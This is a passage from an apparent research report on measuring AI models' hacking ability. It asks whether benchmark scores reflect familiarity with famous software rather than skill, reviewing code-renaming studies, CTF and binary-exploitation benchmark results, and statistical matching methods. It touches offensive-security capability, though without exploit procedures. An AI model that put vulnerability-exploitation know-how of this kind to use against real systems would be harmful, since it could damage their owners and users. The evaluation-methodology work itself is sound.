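Unrelated names hurt performance much more than placeholders did on the first two tasks. Part of the reason is that GPT-4o-mini often followed the misleading names, as another test showed. The models had to choose between the correct description and a description of the code that had supplied the unrelated names. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 99% to 76% with unrelated names but stayed at 99% with placeholders. On the third task, Shen and colleagues changed only one variable's name and chose code in which the surrounding lines were enough to determine the variable's type. None of the results differed from those for the original code by a statistically significant amount.

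`LedgerSuite` seems closer to an unrelated name than to a placeholder, so some of the loss in SchrodingerRepo could come from the name misleading agents. Removing a misleading name can even help. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), models recognised algorithms better when the code had random names, with F1 rising by 3 to 10 points, possibly because a vague name like "sort" had led them to the wrong algorithm.

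*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham et al., 2025) found that disguising names affected some kinds of code much more than others. In one example, GPT-4o correctly identified a program as a Minesweeper game, but after the renaming it described the code line by line without recognising the game. Across a set of such programs, the quality of its summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 on a 100-point scale, and three other models lost between 11 and 20 points. These drops are weak evidence that the models remembered the programs, because any reader can tell what a program is from a class called `MinesweeperGame`. Solutions to programming contests have much less informative names, often a single letter, and the scores for models' summaries of them changed by less than 6 points.

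Le and colleagues also asked models for a program's output, which depends only on what the code does. Renaming still reduced the share of correct answers, from 85.7% to 76.1% on ordinary classes and from 85.4% to 71.2% on contest solutions. They interpret this as evidence that names help models retrieve memorised patterns. The contest result is more persuasive, since the original names in contest solutions carry so little meaning that removing them should make little difference. However, some of the replacement names were strings of nearly identical characters, which are easy to mix up while tracing a program. Repeating the test with plain placeholders on contest solutions written after the models' cutoffs would better separate the effect of memorisation from that of hard-to-distinguish names.

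Scores on SWE-bench Verified can drop sharply even when the changes to the code have little to do with names. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) rearranged the same 500 tasks so that agents had to consult more files, for example by moving constants out of the code and into separate data files. The program's behaviour stayed the same, but the average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. The paper attributes the drop to weak reasoning across files. Losing the benefit of remembering the projects may also have contributed, since the paper cites earlier work in which models named the buggy file with up to 76% accuracy without seeing the project's structure. Either way, the agents also spent more of their time exploring, so extra exploration alone does not show that a model has lost its memory of a project.

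### Separating lost recognition from confusion

One solution is to use new names that are as informative as the old ones. An evaluator could make several versions of the same project:

| Name | Identifies Django? | Explains what the class does? |
|---|---|---|
| `QuerySet` | Yes | Yes |
| `DatabaseResults` | No | Yes |
| `Class17` | No | No |
| `LedgerSuite` | No | No, and may mislead |

If the score falls between the first and second versions, lost recognition is the likely cause. A further fall with `Class17` would measure how much the model relies on the meaning of names, and a further fall with `LedgerSuite` would show the harm from misleading names. This works only if the new names are good. In the study by Shen and colleagues, a program chose the similar words, and all four models were worse at completing functions with them than with placeholders. A person who knows the project would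 probably need to choose or check the names.

Informative names may also reveal the project. Before trusting the results, an evaluator should show the model some of the disguised code and ask which project it comes from. If the model answers correctly, the score drop will understate how much recognition helps.

The other solution is to disguise an unfamiliar project in the same way. A model cannot recognise private code it has never seen, so any loss in performance there must come from confusion. Subtracting that loss from the loss on the familiar project gives an estimate of the value of recognition. The two projects should start with equally informative names, because disguising a private program already full of cryptic abbreviations would add little confusion and make the disguise look harmless. The tasks should also be about equally difficult, because a fall from 47% is hard to compare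 with a fall from 17%.

People who do not know the project could provide a third comparison. Research cited by Shen and colleagues shows that descriptive names help programmers find some defects faster and that misleading cues give them false first impressions. If a disguise slowed people as much as it slowed a model, there would be little reason to attribute the model's slowdown to lost recognition. But a project unfamiliar to the model is probably a better control, because human testers are expensive, experienced security researchers will already know projects like curl, and people and models may depend on names to different degrees.

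A hacking benchmark also needs a check that the disguised program still contains the flaw. The input that crashed the original vulnerable program should still crash the disguised one, but not a disguised copy that includes the fix. In C, even a harmless-looking rearrangement can change where data sits in memory, which matters for exploitation. Some familiarity will remain whatever the evaluator does, such as knowledge of the file formats the program must read.

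### Renamed code in security tests

Several studies have renamed or rewritten code in security tests, but none combined a well-known project with an unfamiliar control.

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) came closest to an actual hacking evaluation. The researchers disguised 16 small capture-the-flag puzzles and gave them to 13 configurations of nine models. Renaming everything lowered the success rate only from 98.0% to 97.3%, but the researchers had chosen puzzles that models could already solve, which left little room for a larger effect. When they had also added redundant code or comments, renaming lowered the success rate by a further 1 to 8 points. The largest drop, from 64.0% to 55.7%, was on the most cluttered puzzles.

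Nearly 98% of failures in that experiment happened because the agent reached its 200,000-token limit. As with SchrodingerRepo, the disguise seems to have made agents work longer rather than reach wrong answers. These puzzles are not part of any famous project, so the extra work probably reflects confusion, or perhaps the loss of remembered solutions, more than the loss of familiarity with software.

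Renaming also made little difference when models only had to recognise vulnerable code. Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, renamed the variables, methods and classes in the OWASP Benchmark, a public suite of more than 2,000 Java test cases:

| Model | F1, original | F1, renamed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| o3-mini | 0.86 | 0.86 |
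| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The average loss among the ten best models was about 0.02. The test examples are short and were written for testing, so the model does not have to search a large program. In SchrodingerRepo, names seemed to matter most for that kind of search.

Names in such suites can also reveal the answer. File names in the Juliet suite, which has more than 80,000 cases, include phrases like "SQL_Injection", and *OpenAnt* reports similar patterns in OWASP's cases. Such names would help even a model that had never seen either suite. A drop after renaming could therefore come from losing these hints, so an evaluator should remove them from both versions before comparing the two.

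The effects were much larger in a hardware competition, though memory had little to do with it. Competition organisers had inserted 50 flaws into OpenTitan, an open-source chip design. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of finding them with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In one, the model saw a list of differences between the modified design and the original. In the other, it saw the modified design and could retrieve related parts of the original.

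| Information given | Flaws found, before → after rewriting | Reports that were correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| List of differences | 83.3% → 54.3% | 67.2% → 15.5% |
| Modified design, with retrieval | 77.1% → 48.9% | 69.2% → 15.3% |

Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models were comparing text rather than reasoning about security. That seems too strong, at least for the models that received only a list of differences, because they had nothing else to analyse. Rewriting the code fills that list with harmless changes, which would produce more false alarms from a human reader too. The experiment is still relevant to planted bugs, which a model might spot by comparing the code with the original from memory. This would presumably help the model less than having the original in front of it.

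Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* and found that rewriting code without changing its behaviour sometimes lowered and sometimes raised the models' ability to detect flaws.

### Compiled programs without names

Compiling a program removes its comments and most of its layout, and developers can also strip out the function names. This naturally disguises the code, and attackers often face programs in this form. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 tasks built from real flaws in 53 widely used open-source projects. The agent receives a vulnerable compiled program and a patched one, both without names, and no description of the flaw. It must produce an input that triggers the flaw only in the vulnerable version, and then try to exploit it.

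| Agent | Flaws triggered | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

Strong agents can find flaws in these projects without the original names. The results do not show how much the names would have helped, because no agent attempted the same tasks with source code. Scores on CyberGym, the source of many of the tasks, are not a fair comparison, because CyberGym agents get a description of the flaw, while CyberBinGym agents get a patched program to compare. Without the patched program, Codex's success rate at triggering flaws fell from 90% to 55% on a set of 20 tasks.

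In the runs they inspected, Wijayadi and colleagues saw no apparent sign that the model had memorised specific flaws. But a stripped program still contains text such as error messages, which could identify the project and let the model use what it knows about that project. The researchers suggest disguising both versions of each program in future work, but warn that this would also make the analysis harder.

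Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the value of function names in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*. Their agents searched 12 Windows components for unknown flaws, with no hint about where to look. GPT-6 Sol reported 37% fewer distinct bugs when the researchers withheld the symbols, which supply function names. Microsoft does not publish the source code of these components, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on much of it. The names could still have helped it recall published research on Windows, but they probably helped mostly by indicating what each function does.

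In SchrodingerRepo, by comparison, the four models lost between 8% and 25% of their successes. The loss of meaning alone could therefore explain drops of that size. The comparison is rough because a compiled program without symbols gives a reader far fewer other clues than renamed Python does.

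## Matching and modelling test results to separate familiarity from skill

An evaluator can leave the software undisguised and compare results on high-exposure and low-exposure tasks that are otherwise alike. Statisticians call this matching. It needs only the scores and some facts about each task, but it can account only for measured differences.

### How matching can reverse a result

Suppose one model attempts 400 tasks, half from high-exposure software and half from low-exposure software. These results are invented:

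| | Heavily audited | Lightly audited | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure | 64 of 160 (40%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 92 of 200 (46%) |
| Low exposure | 10 of 40 (25%) | 88 of 160 (55%) | 98 of 200 (49%) |
| Difference, in points | +15 | +15 | −3 |

Overall, the model does slightly worse on software it has seen more often, but among tasks with similar audit histories, it does 15 points better on that software. The overall comparison is misleading because 80% of the high-exposure tasks are heavily audited, compared with 20% of the low-exposure ones. Heavy auditing lowers the success rate by 30 points and is 60 percentage points more common in the high-exposure group, so the formula for the crude slope gives the same overall difference, 15 + (−30 × 0.6) = −3.

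The evaluator matches each high-exposure task with a low-exposure task at the same audit level. There are enough tasks for 40 heavily audited pairs and 40 lightly audited ones. In the matched sample, the model should solve about 55% of the high-exposure tasks and 40% of the low-exposure ones, which recovers the 15-point difference.

### The procedure

Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, separates the design of a comparison from the analysis of its outcomes. For a hacking evaluation, the whole procedure looks like this:

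1. Divide the tasks into high and low exposure for the model being tested.
2. Choose the characteristics on which the two groups should be alike.
3. Match the tasks.
4. Check whether the matched groups really are alike, and repeat the matching if they aren't.
5. Look at the scores and estimate the difference.
6. Report the estimate along with the choices that led to it.

The evaluator shouldn't use the scores before the fifth step. Stuart explains that this lets an analyst try many ways of matching and keep the one with the best balance, without being able to pick the one that gives the result they want. If the scores are already public, the evaluator could publish a plan first or ask a colleague who hasn't seen them to do the matching.

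The exposure groups should have a gap between them, for example by using only the top and bottom thirds of the projects. Exposure estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, which would put some projects near a single dividing line in the wrong group and make the difference between the groups look smaller. The evaluator should also record how far apart the groups are. If typical exposure is 100 times as high in one group as in the other, a difference of 15 points is 7.5 points per tenfold increase in exposure.

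Stuart recommends matching on everything related to both exposure and the outcome, and excluding anything that exposure might have affected. For hacking tasks, the most important variables to match on are probably the programming language, the size of the code, the type of bug, the audit history and the hints the agent receives. Search speed and GitHub stars should generally be left out, as explained earlier. Stuart also notes that, in small samples, including variables that strongly predict exposure but have no separate connection to the outcome makes the estimate less precise.

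Code size is easy to measure and can predict a lot. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained a classifier to spot vulnerable C and C++ functions from 23 simple measurements, such as the number of loops, local variables and `goto` statements. Its F1 score was 0.20, compared with 0.21 for the best language model they tested. A classifier that used only one of the measurements achieved over 90% of the language models' performance. When the researchers changed a measurement, the language models' predictions tended to shift by a similar amount. These were mostly small models judging single functions, so the result may not apply to a current agent that can run the program. But Simecek and colleagues also found that newer models missed more flaws in larger files.

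### Exact matching and coarsened exact matching

Under exact matching, two tasks form a pair only if they have the same value for every characteristic. This method is the easiest to defend, but few pairs remain when there are several characteristics to match. Stuart recounts that in 1947 Chapin started with groups of 671 and 523 people and found only 23 pairs who matched exactly on six characteristics. Two hacking tasks are even less likely to match if one of the characteristics is the exact number of lines of code.

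Iacus, King and Porro (2012), in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking*, describe a more practical version called coarsened exact matching. The analyst first groups similar values together, then matches exactly on the groups. Reasonable groups for hacking tasks might be:

| Characteristic | Groups |
|---|---|
| Language | C or C++; Java; Python; other |
| Size of the vulnerable component | Under 1,000 lines; 1,000 to 10,000; over 10,000 |
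| Bug type | Memory error; injection; access control; other |
| Continuous fuzzing | Under 1 year; 1 to 3 years; over 3 years |
| Hints | None; short description; full report |

The evaluator then drops every combination that contains only high-exposure or only low-exposure tasks. After matching, a regression can use the original values to adjust for the differences that remain within each group.

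Iacus and colleagues stress that the analyst decides in advance how different two matched units may be. Narrowing the groups for one characteristic doesn't loosen the limit on any other. The groups should also follow real divisions in the subject. In their example of years of education, finishing high school or college matters more than one more year. In the table, the fuzzing groups are narrower at the low end because the early years of fuzzing matter most.

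One drawback is the number of combinations in the table, which is 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432. A benchmark as large as CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks, would average 3.5 tasks per combination, and many combinations would have tasks from only one exposure group. Wider groups would keep more tasks in the comparison but allow larger differences within each group.

Wan (2026) argues in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching* that users often overlook the differences remaining within matched groups because of the word "exact". Suppose that among projects with over three years of fuzzing, the famous ones typically have nine years and the obscure ones four. If each tenfold increase in fuzzing time lowers scores by 20 points, the extra fuzzing still puts the famous projects about 7 points behind after matching (20 × log₁₀(9/4) ≈ 7). A regression on the original values can remove this remaining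 effect, but only if the regression has the right form. In Wan's simulations, coarsened exact matching worked about as well as its main rival when there were few characteristics and the analyst adjusted afterwards. With many characteristics, it discarded so much data that the estimates became unstable.

### Propensity scores and the dispute over them

The rival method is propensity-score matching. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) showed that an analyst can replace all the measured characteristics with one number, the propensity score. This is the probability that a unit with given characteristics receives the treatment. Here, it is the probability that a task with those characteristics has high exposure. In the invented benchmark, the score is 160/200 = 0.8 for a heavily audited task and 40/200 = 0.2 for a lightly audited one.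 Because audit level is the only characteristic, matching on the score is the same as matching on audit level.

When the score depends on several characteristics, very different tasks can have the same score. For example, a heavily audited Java library and a lightly audited C parser might both score 0.5 and be paired. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that among tasks with the same score, the high-exposure and low-exposure groups have the same distribution of characteristics. Individual pairs may be poorly matched, but the differences cancel out over many pairs. The average difference in test results is then an unbiased estimate of the effect of exposure, provided that the evaluator has measured every confounder and that each kind of task could occur at either exposure level. The true score is normally unknown, so analysts estimate it, usually with logistic regression.

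King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, object that matching on a propensity score imitates an experiment in which a coin toss assigns each subject to a group. Such an experiment balances the groups only on average. Matching on the characteristics themselves imitates a better experiment, in which the researcher first pairs similar subjects and then tosses a coin within each pair. Pairing balances the groups in the experiment the researcher actually runs.

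They also argue that the method can do harm. Analysts often discard the pairs whose scores differ most, hoping to improve the match. Once the groups are balanced on average, this amounts to deleting data at random. For example, two groups that each contain one C task and one Java task are perfectly balanced. If the evaluator randomly deletes one task from each group, the two remaining tasks will be in different languages half the time.

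King and Nielsen tested this on 100 simulated datasets with a known effect, fitting 512 different regressions to each. As they discarded more pairs, the 512 estimates at first came closer together and then spread far apart. The largest estimate also moved further from the truth. They saw similar patterns in data from two published studies and in almost all of more than 20 unpublished datasets.

Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, replies that this is ordinary chance variation. Small randomised trials also have unbalanced groups, but nobody calls randomisation biased. King and Nielsen measured imbalance as a distance, which is never negative, so mismatches in opposite directions could not cancel out. Their evidence of bias came from selecting the largest of the 512 estimates. Wan also sees no reason to keep discarding pairs once the groups are balanced.

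Under its assumptions, the method is unbiased on average over many benchmarks, but an evaluator has only one, and chance imbalance can make that result wrong. King and Nielsen chose the largest estimate because they believe researchers tend to favour estimates that suit their hypothesis, often without realising it. An evaluator who commits to one analysis before seeing the scores avoids most of that problem.

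Matching is also difficult when too few low-exposure tasks are good matches for the high-exposure ones. If the evaluator matches all 200 high-exposure tasks and uses each low-exposure task only once, 120 heavily audited tasks are paired with lightly audited ones. The comparison then includes every task, so the estimate returns to the crude −3. Evaluators can avoid the bad pairs by dropping tasks that have no good match or by using some low-exposure tasks more than once. *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (2019) argues that King and Nielsen's alternatives would worsen the problems it finds with using each unit only once.

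For a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, coarsened exact matching on the two or three most important characteristics, followed by a regression for the rest, seems best because readers can see which tasks the evaluator compared and argue about whether they are similar. Propensity scores become more attractive with thousands of tasks and many characteristics. King co-invented coarsened exact matching and Wan defends propensity scores in both papers, so it also makes sense to run both methods and compare the results.

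### Checking the match

A common check is the standardised mean difference. For each characteristic, the evaluator subtracts one group's average from the other's and divides by a typical standard deviation:

d = (mean₁ − mean₀) / √((variance₁ + variance₀) / 2)

In the invented benchmark, the share of heavily audited tasks is 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other, and the variance in each group is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing the difference in shares by the standard deviation gives a standardised difference of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 before matching, and it falls to 0 afterwards. Wan's 2024 paper gives the usual rule of thumb that values between −0.1 and 0.1 are acceptable.

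That limit is strict for a small benchmark. With 80 tasks in each group, chance gives *d* a standard deviation of about √(2/80) = 0.16, so even a randomised experiment would exceed the limit on any given characteristic about half the time. An evaluator who finds a *d* of 0.15 should probably adjust for that characteristic in a regression, because discarding more tasks would increase the imbalance expected from chance.

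Two groups can also have equal averages but different combinations of characteristics. One group might have heavily audited C tasks and lightly audited Java tasks while the other has the reverse. Iacus and colleagues therefore compare the share of each group that falls in each combination, add up the absolute differences and halve the total. The result is 0 if the groups have the same mix and 1 if they have no combination in common. In the invented benchmark, it is 0.6 before matching, so the two distributions overlap by only 40%.

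### What matching costs

Matching reduced 400 tasks to 160. If tasks at the same audit level are independent, the standard error of the 15-point difference is about 7.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 30 points. *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses* reports a lack of consensus on whether to treat matched samples as pairs or as independent groups, so a report should state which approach it uses.

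The estimate also depends on which tasks the evaluator keeps. The evaluator has to choose 40 of the 160 heavily audited, high-exposure tasks and 40 of the 160 lightly audited, low-exposure ones. Choosing again at random would typically change the estimate by about 5 points. *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores* describes a related problem, where the estimate depends on the order of matching.

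Weighting avoids the random choice and most of the waste. The formula that Iacus and colleagues use counts each high-exposure task once, each heavily audited low-exposure task 160/40 = 4 times, and each lightly audited low-exposure task 40/160 = 0.25 times. The low-exposure success rate becomes 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 55% = 31%, compared with 46% for high exposure. The difference is again 15 points, but the interval narrows to about 2 to 28.

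Both intervals are too narrow, however, because tasks from the same project are not independent. They share authors, coding habits and build tools, so a model that solves one is more likely to solve another. Suppose that each project supplies eight tasks, which is about CyberGym's average, and that results within a project have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the estimate then increases by this factor:

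1 + (tasks per project − 1) × correlation = 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4

The interval widens by the square root of 2.4, or about 1.55:

| Method | Difference, in points | 95% interval if tasks are independent | 95% interval with eight tasks per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 matched pairs | +15 | 0 to 30 | −8 to 38 |
| All 400 tasks, weighted | +15 | 2 to 28 | −5 to 35 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 means that, when the average success rate is 50%, projects' true success rates have a standard deviation of about 22 points. The 80 pairs come from only ten projects in each exposure group, so a few unusually easy projects in one group could produce the whole difference.

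More tasks from the same projects would help little. With a correlation of 0.2, a project provides at most as much information as five independent tasks, however many tasks it supplies. Even with unlimited tasks from those 20 projects, the interval would extend about 18 points in each direction. In CyberGym, the 103 tasks from GNU Binutils would provide about as much information as five tasks from five separate projects. An evaluator who has to drop tasks should therefore drop them first from projects that have many.

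The evaluator would need about 370 pairs, drawn from 46 projects in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points. CyberGym has 188 projects, so this would be feasible if about half of them had suitable partners.

### When no comparable tasks exist

Matching needs overlap, which means that both high-exposure and low-exposure tasks exist for each combination of the other characteristics. Suppose every high-exposure task in the invented benchmark were heavily audited and every low-exposure task lightly audited. The model would solve 40% of the first group and 55% of the second, and several explanations would fit equally well:

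| Effect of familiarity | Effect of heavy auditing | Resulting difference |
|---|---|---|
| +15 | −30 | −15 |
| 0 | −15 | −15 |
| −15 | 0 | −15 |

Collecting more tasks of the same two kinds would measure the −15 more precisely but would not help decide between the explanations. Stuart gives the example of a survey in which every teenager who uses drugs heavily also drinks heavily, so nobody can separate the effects of the drugs from the effects of the alcohol. HoF-Bench has a similar problem because its most heavily reviewed projects are all in C.

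If a benchmark lacks only one combination of exposure and auditing, a statistical model will fill the gap with an assumption. For example, a language model might solve 70% of lightly audited and 40% of heavily audited high-exposure tasks, and 20% of lightly audited low-exposure tasks, on a benchmark with no heavily audited low-exposure tasks. A straight-line model subtracts the same 30 points for heavy auditing and predicts an impossible success rate of −10% for the missing combination. A logistic model, which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, predicts 7%. Both models fit the three observed rates exactly, but the first implies that familiarity adds 50 points on heavily audited software, and the second implies 33. King and Nielsen call this model dependence. A more sophisticated model might give a more believable prediction, but it would still have no data from the missing combination.

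Iacus and colleagues list three options for an analyst who lacks suitable matches for some units: give up on the estimate, extrapolate from a model, or limit the conclusion to the units that have matches. Limiting the conclusion is usually the best option for a hacking evaluation, as long as the report states which tasks the result covers. An analyst who also wants an overall figure can calculate the matched and extrapolated parts separately and publish both.

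An evaluator with enough computing time can sometimes create the missing tasks by fuzzing an obscure project for months and fixing the bugs found. The project would then be a low-exposure, heavily audited target for open-ended discovery. The evaluator has to start with an obscure project because nobody can remove an existing model's knowledge of the Linux kernel.

### A model for many projects and many AI systems

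Matching becomes awkward when an evaluator wants to compare several models and use exposure as a continuous measure. A regression can do both. Simecek and colleagues provide a good starting point in the model that they fitted to HoF-Bench, which takes its form from Georg Rasch's 1960 work on intelligence and attainment tests:

logit(p) = a + model strength − task difficulty

Here *p* is the probability of solving the task, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), or the log-odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 73% has log-odds of 1. Strength and difficulty both average zero, so *a* is the log-odds that an average model solves an average task. A model with a strength of 1 would solve 73% of tasks that an average model has a 50% chance of solving.

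Simecek and colleagues found that a model's repeated attempts at one flaw were more alike than independent attempts with the same chance of success would be. Their statistical model predicted the results much better when it allowed for this. Four attempts at one task therefore give less information than four separate tasks, and an evaluator who counts them as separate will get an uncertainty interval that is too narrow. Letting some flaws distinguish between strong and weak models more sharply than others didn't improve the predictions.

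The Rasch model estimates how difficult each task is without explaining why. To study familiarity, an evaluator can add exposure and audit history:

logit(p) = a + s + b × exposure + h × exposure + g × auditing + project effect − task difficulty

The simplest version sets exposure to 0 for low and 1 for high, and auditing to 0 for light and 1 for heavy. The terms then have these meanings:

| Term | Meaning | Value in the invented benchmark |
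|---|---|---|
| a | Log-odds for an average model on a typical low-exposure, lightly audited task | 0.20, or 55% |
| s | One model's strength on low-exposure tasks, compared with the average model | Needs several models |
| b | Gain from high exposure for an average model, with auditing held constant | About +0.67, which nearly doubles the odds |
| h | How much more or less than average one model gains from high exposure | Needs several models |
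| g | Change caused by heavy auditing, with exposure held constant | About −1.28, which divides the odds by 3.6 |
| Project effect | What makes all of a project's tasks easier or harder, apart from exposure and auditing | Needs project names |
| Task difficulty | What makes one task harder than others in its project | Needs task-level results |

Language, code size, bug type and hints would enter in the same way as auditing. If the evaluator instead measures exposure on a base-10 logarithmic scale, *b* becomes the gain per tenfold increase in exposure, and *s* becomes the model's strength at the exposure level the evaluator sets to zero. That level should be low if the aim is to compare skill on unfamiliar software.

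The model-by-exposure term, *h*, matters most for rankings. In the earlier example where familiarity put model A ahead of the more skilled model B, B would have the higher *s* and A the higher *h*. The evaluator should also include a model-by-auditing term, because a stronger model may be hindered less by heavily audited code, and without that term the evaluator could mistake the difference for a greater benefit from familiarity.

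If the regression fits a separate, unrestricted difficulty for each task, the difficulties can absorb the whole effect of exposure, because a task's exposure is nearly the same for every model. For example, the regression could treat all the curl tasks as easy and fit the results without *b*. The usual solution is to model task difficulties as varying randomly around the values predicted by exposure, auditing and the other characteristics. Estimates of *h* don't have this problem, because they depend on how the gap between models changes from one task to another.

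The regression needs project effects because an evaluator normally measures exposure once per project. Without them, it would treat Binutils as 103 separate pieces of evidence about exposure, although all of the project's results share one exposure value, and the estimate of *b* would look far more certain than it is. HoF-Bench's eight repositories provide only eight exposure values, too few to separate the effect of exposure from those of auditing, language and other differences between projects. The benchmark could still show whether some models do relatively better than others on its famous projects.

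The uncertainty also matters when the aim is just to rank models. Simecek and colleagues cite Buran and Cadek, who found that conventional reporting understates the uncertainty in benchmark scores even when it ranks the models correctly.

### Confounders that nobody measured

Matching and regression both assume that the evaluator has measured all the important confounders. The evaluator could miss one, such as how well a program's input format is documented. Famous programs may be more likely to read well-documented formats, and the documentation could help a model even if the program was not in its training data.

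VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value to show how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. It starts from the ratio of the two success rates, *R*:

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that when a result is a difference between two rates, an analyst can calculate the E-value from the ratio of the adjusted rates, *R*. For 55% against 40%, *R* is 1.375 and the E-value is 1.375 + √(1.375 × 0.375) ≈ 2.1. A hidden factor could explain the whole 15-point gain if, after accounting for the matched variables, it were 2.1 times as common among the high-exposure tasks and made success 2.1 times as likely. If one of these ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger. For example, a factor that made success only 1.5 times as likely would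 have to be 5.5 times as common among the high-exposure tasks.

Whether 2.1 is reassuring depends on how strong such factors usually are, and auditing provides a comparison. In the invented benchmark, heavy auditing is four times as common in the high-exposure group, and a model is about twice as likely to solve a lightly audited task as a heavily audited one. A hidden factor as strong as auditing that raised scores instead of lowering them could therefore produce the entire gain.

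The evaluator should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. When the interval accounts for there being eight tasks per project, it includes zero, so that E-value is 1. Chance could therefore explain the result without any hidden confounder, and reporting only the E-value of 2.1 would overstate the evidence.

One criticism of the E-value is that it only restates the effect. The formula uses only *R*, so any two studies with the same ratio get the same E-value, even if one measured all the likely confounders and the other measured none. The E-value also doesn't account for errors in the exposure estimates or biased selection of tasks. Researchers may treat an E-value above 2 as a pass without asking what the unmeasured confounder could be.

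VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people can misuse E-values and that Blum and colleagues had documented examples, but reply that the alternative is often worse. Blum and colleagues also examined 69 papers that didn't report E-values, from the same journals, and 52 of them apparently didn't discuss unmeasured confounding. The E-value is a reasonable minimum for a hacking evaluation, but a list of plausible hidden factors, with rough estimates of how common they are in each group, would be more informative.

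### What a report should disclose

Evaluators could make this kind of analysis much easier by publishing results for each task and project. Simecek and colleagues break down HoF-Bench's results by language and repository but not by popularity, though others could add that breakdown from the raw results. Anyone with task-level scores for CyberGym could roughly break them down by popularity, using the star counts that its builders publish.

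A report that claims to separate familiarity from skill should include:

- the question that the estimate answers, and the kinds of software to which it applies;
- how the evaluator estimated exposure for each model, as of what date, and how large the errors might be;
- where the line between high and low exposure lies, and how far apart the groups are;
- the characteristics used for matching, the groups chosen for each, and whether the evaluator fixed these choices before seeing any scores;
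- the number of tasks and projects in every combination before and after matching, including the empty combinations;
- the balance between the groups before and after matching;
- the crude success rates next to the adjusted ones;
- a confidence interval that allows for several tasks per project and repeated attempts at each task;
- the results of any other analyses the evaluator tried, including different dividing lines, matching methods and random selections of tasks;
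- the most plausible unmeasured confounders, with E-values for both the estimate and the end of the interval nearest to no effect;
- the result of every attempt at every task, with the project's name, so that other people can repeat the analysis with better estimates of exposure.
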